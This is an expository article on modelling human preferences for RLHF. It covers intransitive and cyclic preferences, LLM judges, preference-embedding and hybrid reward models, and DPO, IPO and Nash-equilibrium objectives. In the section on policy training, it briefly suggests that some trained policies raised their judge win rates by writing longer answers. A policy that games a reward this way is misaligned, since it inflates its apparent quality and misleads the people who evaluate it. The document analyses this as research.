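P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k w_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(r_k(i) − r_k(j)) ]

Component k has its own rewards r_k and supplies a share w_k of the answers, each of which is a coin flip with probability α_k. The effective number of components, e raised to the entropy of the shares, summarises the result. It equals 1 when one component supplies every answer and 2 when two contribute equally.

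| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
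| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark four fits, out of 29, that converged poorly, so those numbers are unreliable. The values near 5 are also doubtful, because five was the maximum the researchers allowed, and in tests on artificial data their method worked well with up to four components but less well with five.

The human figure of 2.57 comes from the public's votes in the Moral Machine experiment. In the largest component, with 59% of the weight, votes tended to spare children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they tended to spare doctors and executives over those groups. A third component had the remaining 15%. A single reward would average these preferences into a ranking that may match none of them.

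For the language models, extra components need not represent different values. They can reflect confusion about a fact, as when DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one.

The mixture also leaves much of the intransitivity unexplained. Gemma 4 31B had a single component on the moral dilemmas, and OLMo 3 7B had one on half-lives, yet both clearly violated strong stochastic transitivity, which no single component of this kind can do. When Chawla and colleagues predicted choices for held-out pairs, the mixture usually did at least as well as one Bradley-Terry model. It improved predictions most on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On jokes it gained little or nothing, even though five of the seven models appeared to have more than one component.

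### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of people to compare responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older OpenAI models in this role. They had the judge compare three language models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time and in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when all three were about equally good.

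GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles 21% to 23% of the time. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles 25% of the time, so this judge was close to having no stable preferences. Its choices depended heavily on which answer came first, and this position bias affected more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements sometimes formed cycles even when the order of the answers did not affect any of its choices, so position bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but produced more intransitive preferences.

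When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they no longer found any three of the 20 language models that beat each other in a cycle. The win rates still deviated slightly from the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%.

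Small errors like this still changed the rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same position regardless of the opponent chosen. They then compared every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Although the Bradley-Terry model did not fit the preferences exactly, it summarized them better than win rates against one opponent did.

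### What human preference data can show

Researchers can rarely measure cycles in human preferences directly from ordinary RLHF datasets. Many contain only one pair of responses per prompt. When there are more, developers usually pay for just one label per comparison, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Rankings like those in InstructGPT's data exclude cycles by design.

Even a set of labels that forms a cycle is weak evidence against a latent reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, three independent labels, one per pair, form a cycle 13% of the time. The two directions of the cycle are equally likely under any Bradley-Terry model, which is equivalent to saying that the log-odds add.

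Truly cyclic preferences would favour one direction around the cycle. If Condorcet's three groups labelled the responses, with a different random annotator for each pair, the labels would follow the majority cycle 30% of the time and the reverse cycle 4% of the time. Detecting this difference would require many labels for the same three pairs. If each annotator labelled all three pairs, the data would also show whether individuals gave cyclic answers or the cycle appeared only when their labels were pooled. With Condorcet's groups, it would appear only in the pooled labels, because each member ranks the three responses consistently.

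Cycles this hard to detect are arguably not a good reason to abandon the Bradley-Terry model, since noise and disagreement between annotators can hide a small violation. This argument is weakest for responses of similar quality, where GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were most often intransitive. A well-trained policy may produce mostly such responses.

### When the fitted reward follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues defend reward models differently. They asked why RLHF works well even though reward models rank responses by Borda score, and so can fail to put first a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by a majority. They proved that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, the fitted reward ranks first any response that wins all its comparisons in the labelled data. If the labels also fit a complete ranking, the reward recovers it. The first result holds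 because one label per pair makes every observed win rate 0 or 1, so the Borda score just counts wins, and an unbeaten response has the most.

However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single label, which may differ from what most annotators would say. In an earlier example, A beat both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beat C with probability 0.95, so A is the true Condorcet winner. But with one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 38% of the time, so the reward model ranks B first slightly more often than A. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of developers' reluctance to pay for more labels.

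They propose that developers who do collect several labels per pair replace them with one label for the majority's choice before training. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many opponents each one beats, a voting method known as the Copeland rule. With enough labels, A would come first. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority would count the same, so the gaps between rewards would no longer estimate the log-odds. Policy training with a KL penalty depends on those gaps.

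## Models that can represent cyclic preferences

A reward model scores each response separately with one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Researchers have removed this limit in two ways. A pairwise classifier takes both responses as input together. A preference embedding model still processes each response separately but outputs several numbers for it, and a formula combines the numbers of any two responses into a preference probability. A hybrid design adds an ordinary reward to the embedding.

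### Reading both responses at once

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, a pairwise classifier that later papers call PairRM, to pick the best of 11 language models' answers to the same instruction. It takes the instruction followed by two answers and outputs a score for each answer. The difference between the scores is its confidence that the first answer is better. Jiang, Ren and Lin chose this design because answers from good models often differ only slightly and a network that reads both can compare the details directly, not because they wanted to represent cycles.

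A classifier of this kind can represent any cycle, because its outputs for three pairs do not have to agree with one ranking. However, PairRanker's training data provided little basis for learning cycles. The labels came from automatic metrics that measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer. Each metric ranks the answers, so the labels could form a cycle only if several metrics disagreed, as Condorcet's three groups do.

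The main drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing every pair among K responses in both orders takes K(K − 1) runs of the network. For 100 responses, that is 9,900 runs, compared with 100 for a reward model.

Both orders are necessary because the result can depend on which response comes first. Language models encode the position of each word, and in most of them a word can draw only on the words before it, so the model processes the two responses differently. PairRanker's developers shuffled the order during training to reduce the effect, but Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs of such classifiers remain highly asymmetric. Suppose a classifier gives A a 0.7 chance of winning when A comes first, and gives B a 0.5 chance when B comes first. The two probabilities sum to 1.2 rather than 1, so they don't form a valid general preference model. Averaging A's log-odds over the two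 orders fixes this. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, and their average of 0.42 gives A a 0.60 chance of winning.

There is also no standard way to build these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues describe a version by Munos and colleagues that prompts a language model to choose the better of two summaries and uses the model's raw output for one answer token as the score.

Choosing a single best response from the table of comparisons takes another step. By default, PairRanker picks the response with the largest total margin over all the others. This total is proportional to the row average that gave the reward part of a score table, so the cyclic part doesn't affect the choice. A faster method goes through the responses in random order and keeps the winner of each comparison, which takes only K − 1 comparisons. With a three-way cycle, the last response in the order always wins. For example, if A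 beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the method compares A with B first, it keeps A, which then loses to C.

### A vector for each response

The preference embedding model of Zhang and colleagues avoids most of this cost. In its smallest version, the network reads a prompt and a response and outputs two numbers, (a, b), which are the coordinates of a vector in a plane. The log-odds that response y beats response y′ are

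s(y, y′) = a·b′ − b·a′

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, so the two probabilities for a pair always sum to 1. Presentation order cannot affect the result because the network processes each response separately.

To represent rock-paper-scissors, place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The score of A over B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The scores of B over C and C over A are also 0.866, so each response beats the next with probability 0.70. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first vector to the second. A response therefore beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any response less than half a turn clockwise from it. Multiplying all the scores by 1.6 raises the probabilities to 0.8, which reproduces the cyclic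 table from earlier sections.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second coordinate is the same for every response. If the vectors are (r, 1) and (r′, 1), the score is r × 1 − 1 × r′ = r − r′, the difference in reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become the vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which lie on a straight line and do not circle the origin.

Larger versions use several planes and add up their weighted scores. A second output, which depends only on the prompt, gives each plane a weight of zero or more. Zhang and colleagues hope that different planes will come to represent different qualities, such as helpfulness or style, and that the weights will reflect how much each quality matters for the prompt.

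They also prove that with enough planes the model can represent any table of finite log-odds. For K responses, the construction uses K planes, one for each response. The second coordinate of a response is 1 in its own plane and 0 in the others. Its first coordinate in each plane is half its score over the response assigned to that plane. When responses i and j are compared, planes i and j each contribute half the score of i over j, and the other planes contribute nothing.

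This construction copies the table into the vectors, so it doesn't show that a small embedding is enough. A more compact construction needs only K/2 planes when K is even, but some tables need that many. A thousand responses could require 500 planes, and Zhang and colleagues tested models with one to four. A preference embedding model of fixed size can therefore represent many cycles but not every possible table, which makes it less general than its usual name in papers, the "General Preference Model", suggests.

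This approach still saves computation, because the network runs only once per response, as in a reward model, and the formula then needs only a few multiplications per pair. For 100 responses, this means 100 runs of the network and 4,950 trivial calculations. However, the network can no longer compare two responses' details side by side.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded and training stable. A model with a single plane then can't match Bradley-Terry exactly, because the vectors (r, 1) have different lengths. It can come close if the vectors lie within a narrow angle, where the sine is nearly proportional to the angle, and the plane has a large weight. A model with two planes can match Bradley-Terry exactly for any bounded reward, because the second plane can make up the missing length without affecting the scores.

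### A clear winner above a cycle

Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth, D, beats all of them. This could easily happen if D is the only correct answer and the other three are wrong in different ways. Huang and colleagues point out that a single plane cannot represent these preferences. A vector beats only those within the half turn ahead of it, so the other three would all have to lie in the half turn ahead of D. But vectors within half a turn can be ordered by angle, with each beating all those further on, so they cannot form a cycle.

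Adding a second plane solves the problem. The first plane represents the cycle among the other three responses, with D at the origin, where it scores 0 against each of them. In the second plane, those three share one vector, so they score 0 against each other. D beats all three there because its vector is a quarter turn behind theirs.

Huang and colleagues go further and claim that, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with a response that beats every member of it. Their proof takes responses spaced evenly around a circle and gives each one the same vector in every plane. D's scores against them then follow a sine wave, which averages zero around the circle, so D must lose to some of them. But the proof fixes the vectors in advance. Longer vectors can represent the same preferences in one plane, so the second plane can be used for D,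 as in their own construction.

The claim is still true if the model has to match exact probabilities, but it needs a different example. Suppose each of five responses beats two of the others and loses to two, always by the same margin. Representing these preferences exactly takes two full planes, and their symmetry forces the five vectors to sum to zero. The scores of a sixth response against the five must then also sum to zero, so it can't beat all of them. A third plane would allow a sixth response that does. If the model only has to get the direction of each preference right, two planes are enough. The limitation is therefore narrow, and a slightly larger embedding removes it for any given cycle.

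### Adding the reward back

The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues guarantees room for a winner by giving each response a separate reward r alongside its vector v:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(v, v′)

Here c is the embedding model's score. One language model produces both the reward and the vector, so compute still grows in proportion to the number of responses. Because c is bounded, a response with a large enough reward can be preferred to every response in a cycle. But the implementation clips the reward to a fixed range, so this works only if that range is wide compared with c.

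Since (r, 1) is a vector in a plane, the hybrid amounts to an embedding with one extra plane reserved for the reward, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A two-plane embedding with vectors of any length can represent everything that a hybrid with one cyclic plane can, so any advantage the hybrid has over it must come from being easier to learn.

Any score table splits into a reward part and a cyclic part, and Huang and colleagues present their two terms as these parts. This requires a response's cyclic scores to average zero over its opponents, which they do if the vectors average zero. In a hybrid built on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, the measured average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, compared with 1 for each individual vector, so the zero-average assumption fails by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may account for some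 of the ranking.

The failure doesn't make the predicted probabilities wrong, but it means the size of the cyclic term doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are. A developer could correct the split after training by taking the average vector m for a prompt, subtracting it from each of the prompt's vectors v, and adding c(v, m) to the corresponding reward. All the pairwise scores stay the same, and the cyclic term averages zero. The correction has to be made separately for each prompt, because vectors that average zero over a whole dataset may not do so for a given prompt.

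### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues made cyclic data from UltraFeedback, where a language model had rated each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on either a third criterion or one of the first two. They labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. They trained models based on Gemma-2B for 50 passes through the data and tested them on different pairs from the same data.

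The embedding model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. The Bradley-Terry models scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, which Zhang and colleagues compare to random guessing, though only the third result is exactly at chance. A ranking can match at most two of the preferences in a three-way cycle, so no reward model can exceed 67% if the test covers all three pairs equally. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models came close to that limit.

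Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat the other three on every criterion used. Their models first learned to identify this winner, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75% because it settles three of the six pairs while the other three stay at chance. Accuracy then rose further as the models learned the cycle. An embedding with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from its geometry. The hybrids identified the winner sooner than a two-plane embedding and ended with higher accuracy, which supports the argument that a separate reward makes learning easier.

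These experiments confirm that the models can learn cycles when the data contain them. They don't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. A Bradley-Terry model could have fitted these labels without a cyclic term if its input had included the criterion.

### Benchmarks with right answers

Both teams also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on public benchmarks. In the original RewardBench, a model chooses the better of two responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version in which most questions have one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives average scores in percent, using the best embedding and hybrid sizes each team tried.

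| Benchmark and team | Base model | Bradley-Terry | Embedding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
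| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The largest gain in the table, 7.4 points for the embedding on Gemma-2B, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained both models. The embedding's score fell slightly, but most of the change came from the retrained Bradley-Terry model scoring five points higher. A weak baseline probably caused most of the original gap.

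On RewardBench 2, the embedding does no better than Bradley-Terry with Llama and half a point better with Gemma. The hybrid beats Bradley-Terry by 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, but the average gives every area equal weight, and the smallest has only 102 prompts. If exactly one of two models is right on a tenth of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.9 points.

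Huang and colleagues emphasize Ties, the smallest area, where a question has several correct answers and a model should prefer all of them to any wrong one. The hybrid's lead there over the best alternative is a single prompt with either base model. When all prompts count equally, the hybrid gets 33 more right than Bradley-Terry with Gemma and 32 more with Llama. This is better evidence for the hybrid because it is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts.

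Differences between training runs are another source of noise. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of the hybrid to show that each was useful, the average score usually fell, by up to 1.1 points, but it rose in three of the twelve cases, once by 0.58. A gain of 0.85 is hard to interpret when changes of about that size occur in both directions. Training choices can matter far more. With the same Llama base model, a Bradley-Terry model trained by Malik and colleagues scored 72.8, and another developer's reward model scored 84.1.

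Even a large, reliable gain on this benchmark would not be evidence of cyclic preferences. Malik and colleagues chose the correct responses with methods such as programs that check whether instructions were followed, majority votes on mathematical answers, and manual review. If one response is right and three are wrong, a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the rest gives a perfect score, so a Bradley-Terry model could reach 100% without representing cycles. The hybrid's extra outputs may help the network learn which answers are correct, for reasons unrelated to cycles.

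### What happens when they train a policy

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each preference model, using three rounds of self-play in which the policy's responses compete with one another. The next table gives the final win rates in percent on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the policy with GPT-4-Turbo and corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

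| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13 | 33.13 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| Embedding | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid with a schedule | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

With the same training algorithm, the Gemma-based hybrid beats Bradley-Terry by about three points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The Llama-based hybrid beats it by 0.06 and 0.9 points, respectively. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of one win rate is roughly 1.7 points. The accuracy of the preference models also doesn't reliably predict these results. The Llama hybrid scored 13 points higher than the Gemma hybrid on RewardBench 2 but produced a policy with a lower win rate on AlpacaEval.

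The best results in the table come from a schedule that changes the weights of the hybrid's two terms between rounds. Huang and colleagues describe it as learning overall quality first and cyclic details later. The reward has a weight of 2 and the cyclic term a weight of 0 in the first round, and by the third the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. The policy therefore did best when the cyclic term had less than half its trained weight throughout. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic term dominated early, lowered the Llama hybrid's AlpacaEval score from 41.90 to 38.66, below plain Bradley-Terry. A fair comparison would also require training a policy on Bradley-Terry rewards with the same increase in scale, since larger rewards alone can change the outcome.

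The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues gave mixed results. After three rounds, policies trained with the embedding model had higher raw win rates but lower length-controlled win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons. The policies trained with the embedding model also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embedding may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. The results are equally consistent with the policies having learned to raise their win rates by writing longer answers.

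*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from using a three-plane embedding to train a policy with fresh samples at every step. The method puts each plane's scores on the same scale before combining them, and reduces the weight of any plane that begins to dominate. The policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.92% for similar training with a Bradley-Terry reward, and its answers were shorter.

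Part of this gain comes from the training method. The win rate fell by 3.7 points without the mechanism that reweights the planes, and by about 4 points when all the planes were scaled together. The number of planes made a bigger difference, since a single plane reached only 44.21%. But one plane can already represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so the improvement from one plane to three is not evidence that cycles matter. Umer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to keeping several qualities separate, so that the policy can't raise its score by improving just one of them, such as length. They tested this on one base policy and one preference dataset.

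## What the best policy is, with and without a reward

The definition of the best policy depends on how people's preferences are modelled. If the model gives each response a reward, the penalised objective from the first section defines the best policy, which has an explicit formula. If the model gives only a table of preference probabilities, "best" has several reasonable definitions, which can select different responses.

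### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, policy training maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

To find the best policy, define a candidate

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

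β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. It is usually written without Z as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy produces each response a third of the time, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. The best policy then produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The ratio of A to B is 2.72 to 1, which matches the odds that annotators prefer A to B. Halving β squares that ratio and changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

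The best policy depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. If the reference policy produced A 1% of the time and split the rest equally between B and C, the best policy at β = 1 would produce A only 3.9% of the time and B 70%. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, the formula changes a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million can reach a probability of at most 2.2%.

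### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in reverse, to read a reward off a policy:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response, but Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

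−log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

Developers can minimise this loss on the preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For example, the policy with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 implies rewards of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These differ from 2, 1 and 0 only by a constant.

The inversion works for any reward and assumes nothing about annotators. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model in the next step, when it applies the sigmoid to a difference in rewards and treats the result as a preference probability. So DPO still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF, even when no latent reward fits the preferences. On the cyclic table from earlier sections, with all pairs compared equally often,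 both methods would find equal rewards and leave the reference policy unchanged.

The two methods can give different results when the networks are too limited. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the true reward does not have that form, the paper's error bound for RLHF includes a fixed term that more data cannot remove, while developers can control the corresponding term for DPO by adjusting β.

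### Preferences close to certainty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, placed these methods in a family of objectives that need no reward. The policy plays against a fixed opponent μ, normally the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. An increasing function Ψ turns each preference probability into a payoff, and the policy maximises

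E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from π and y′ from μ. Since μ is fixed, the average payoff of a response acts as an ordinary reward, and the best policy follows from the same formula as before:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( E_{y′∼μ}[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] / β )

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average payoff of y is r(y) minus the opponent's average reward. The opponent's average reward doesn't depend on y, so the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

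This form of the objective shows a weakness of the log-odds. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds 1 to the payoff, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. If annotators always prefer A to B, the payoff is infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect and the best policy never produces B, however large β is.

When few annotators label a pair, the estimated preference probability is often 1 even though the true probability is lower. For example, if the true probability is 0.8 and three annotators label the pair, all three choose the better response 51% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. Two-stage RLHF is partly protected because regularisation and early stopping keep the fitted rewards finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting the reward model in this way is crucial to keeping the policy near the reference policy, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping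 the reward model.

Their remedy is to let Ψ leave the probability as it is. The payoff of a response is then P(y ≻ μ), its chance of beating the opponent, which cannot exceed 1. They call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), and it also has a loss that needs only preference pairs:

( log( π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / ( π(y_l) π_ref(y_w) ) ) − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the winner, while the IPO loss is lowest at a finite distance and rises beyond it.

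The next table gives the probability that the best policy produces A when there are only two responses and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/2. The log-odds column uses β = 1 and the identity column uses β = 0.236, which makes the two policies agree in the first row.

| P(A ≻ B) | Log-odds (RLHF, DPO) | Identity (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
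| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The cap protects against false certainty, but it also limits the policy when annotators really do all agree. In the last row, IPO still has an 11% chance of producing a response that every annotator rejects. A smaller β would reduce that chance but also weaken the penalty on pairs where annotators are divided.

### Choosing against every opponent

IPO needs no latent reward, but its best policy depends on the opponent. For example, preferences might form a cycle in which P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.8 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.7. Without the KL penalty, the best policy is to answer A against an opponent that always answers B, B against one that always answers C, and C against one that always answers A. A developer who collected data from three different models could therefore get three different "best" policies from the same annotators.

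Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed choosing the policy that does best against whichever opponent is worst for it. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a response from π beats a response from π′. The best policy is then

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive the share of comparisons it wins. The shares sum to 1 and the rules treat both players alike, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, this policy is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery.

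If one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium is to produce it every time. In the cycle above no response does, so the policy has to mix. Let a, b and c be its probabilities of producing A, B and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, it loses 0.4 of a win (relative to an even split) whenever it produces B, and gains 0.2 whenever it produces C. Breaking even requires 0.2c = 0.4b. Against B it requires 0.4a = 0.3c, and against C it requires 0.3b = 0.2a. The solution is

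(a, b, c) = (3/9, 2/9, 4/9)

Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share, even though A has the most lopsided win, because beating B 90% of the time gives an opponent a reason to play A, and only C beats A.

A fitted reward leads to a different policy. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B and C win 45% each, so A gets the highest reward. Without a penalty, the reward-maximising policy always answers A, and an opponent that always answers C would beat it 70% of the time.

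### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

The penalised game charges each player for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Against any fixed opponent, a response's chance of winning is an ordinary reward, so the formula from the start of this section gives the best reply. At equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, which means that

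π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β )

The policy π* appears on both sides of this equation, so we cannot compute the exponent without already knowing π*. Unlike the reward formula, the equation has to be solved for π*. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, identify its solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics that describes players who favour better options but don't always take the best one.

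Munos and colleagues proved that the penalised equilibrium exists and is unique. The argument for uniqueness is short. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the equation. Take the logarithm of each version, subtract one from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The reference policy and the constants cancel, leaving

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = (1/β) · [ P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) ]

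A policy beats itself half the time, so the first two terms in the brackets sum to 1. The other two also sum to 1, because they are the probabilities that each policy beats the other. The right-hand side is therefore zero, which leaves no divergence between the two policies, so they are identical. The proof uses only the one constraint on a general preference model, so it holds for preferences with cycles of any kind. Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For instance, if B had an exact copy, the policy could split B's probability between the two in any proportion.

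The next table applies three definitions to the 0.9/0.8/0.7 cycle, with a uniform reference policy. The reward column uses the Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons, and IPO uses a uniform opponent. Each entry gives the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Penalty weight β | Fitted reward | IPO | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429, 0.286, 0.286 | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | 0.355, 0.319, 0.326 |
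| 0.1 | 0.966, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.392, 0.225, 0.383 |
| 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.341, 0.219, 0.440 |
| No penalty | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.222, 0.444 |

In the first row, the IPO and equilibrium policies are almost the same because the strong penalty keeps both players close to the reference policy. Playing against the equilibrium policy is then nearly the same as playing against the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the IPO policy is optimized fully against its fixed opponent, while the equilibrium policy has to account for an opponent that adapts.

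A penalised equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of one half. At β = 0.1, a policy that always answers A would beat it 51.3% of the time. That policy still does worse in the penalised game, because it incurs a penalty of 0.11.

The formulas for IPO and the equilibrium differ only in the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that the policy that minimises the IPO loss is the equilibrium if IPO trains on pairs sampled from the current policy, with fresh labels from a preference model, instead of on a fixed dataset. The same change does not make DPO find the equilibrium. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF policy is still a solution of DPO with fresh samples.

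### Counting wins or adding up reward

The definitions agree when a latent reward exists and the policy has no penalty or other restriction, because the response with the highest reward also beats every other. With a penalty they can differ, because the reward formula puts r(y) in the exponent while the game puts a win probability there, and the sigmoid that converts reward gaps into win probabilities compresses large gaps.

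Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Let A, B and C have rewards of log 9 ≈ 2.20, log 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0. Suppose the policy may produce A only if it produces C twice as often, perhaps because it cannot fully separate the two. If it produces A a third of the time and C the rest, its average reward is 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always producing B. Yet B beats that mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. A's high reward raises the average a lot, but each comparison A wins still counts as only one win. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act as a softer version of the same restriction.

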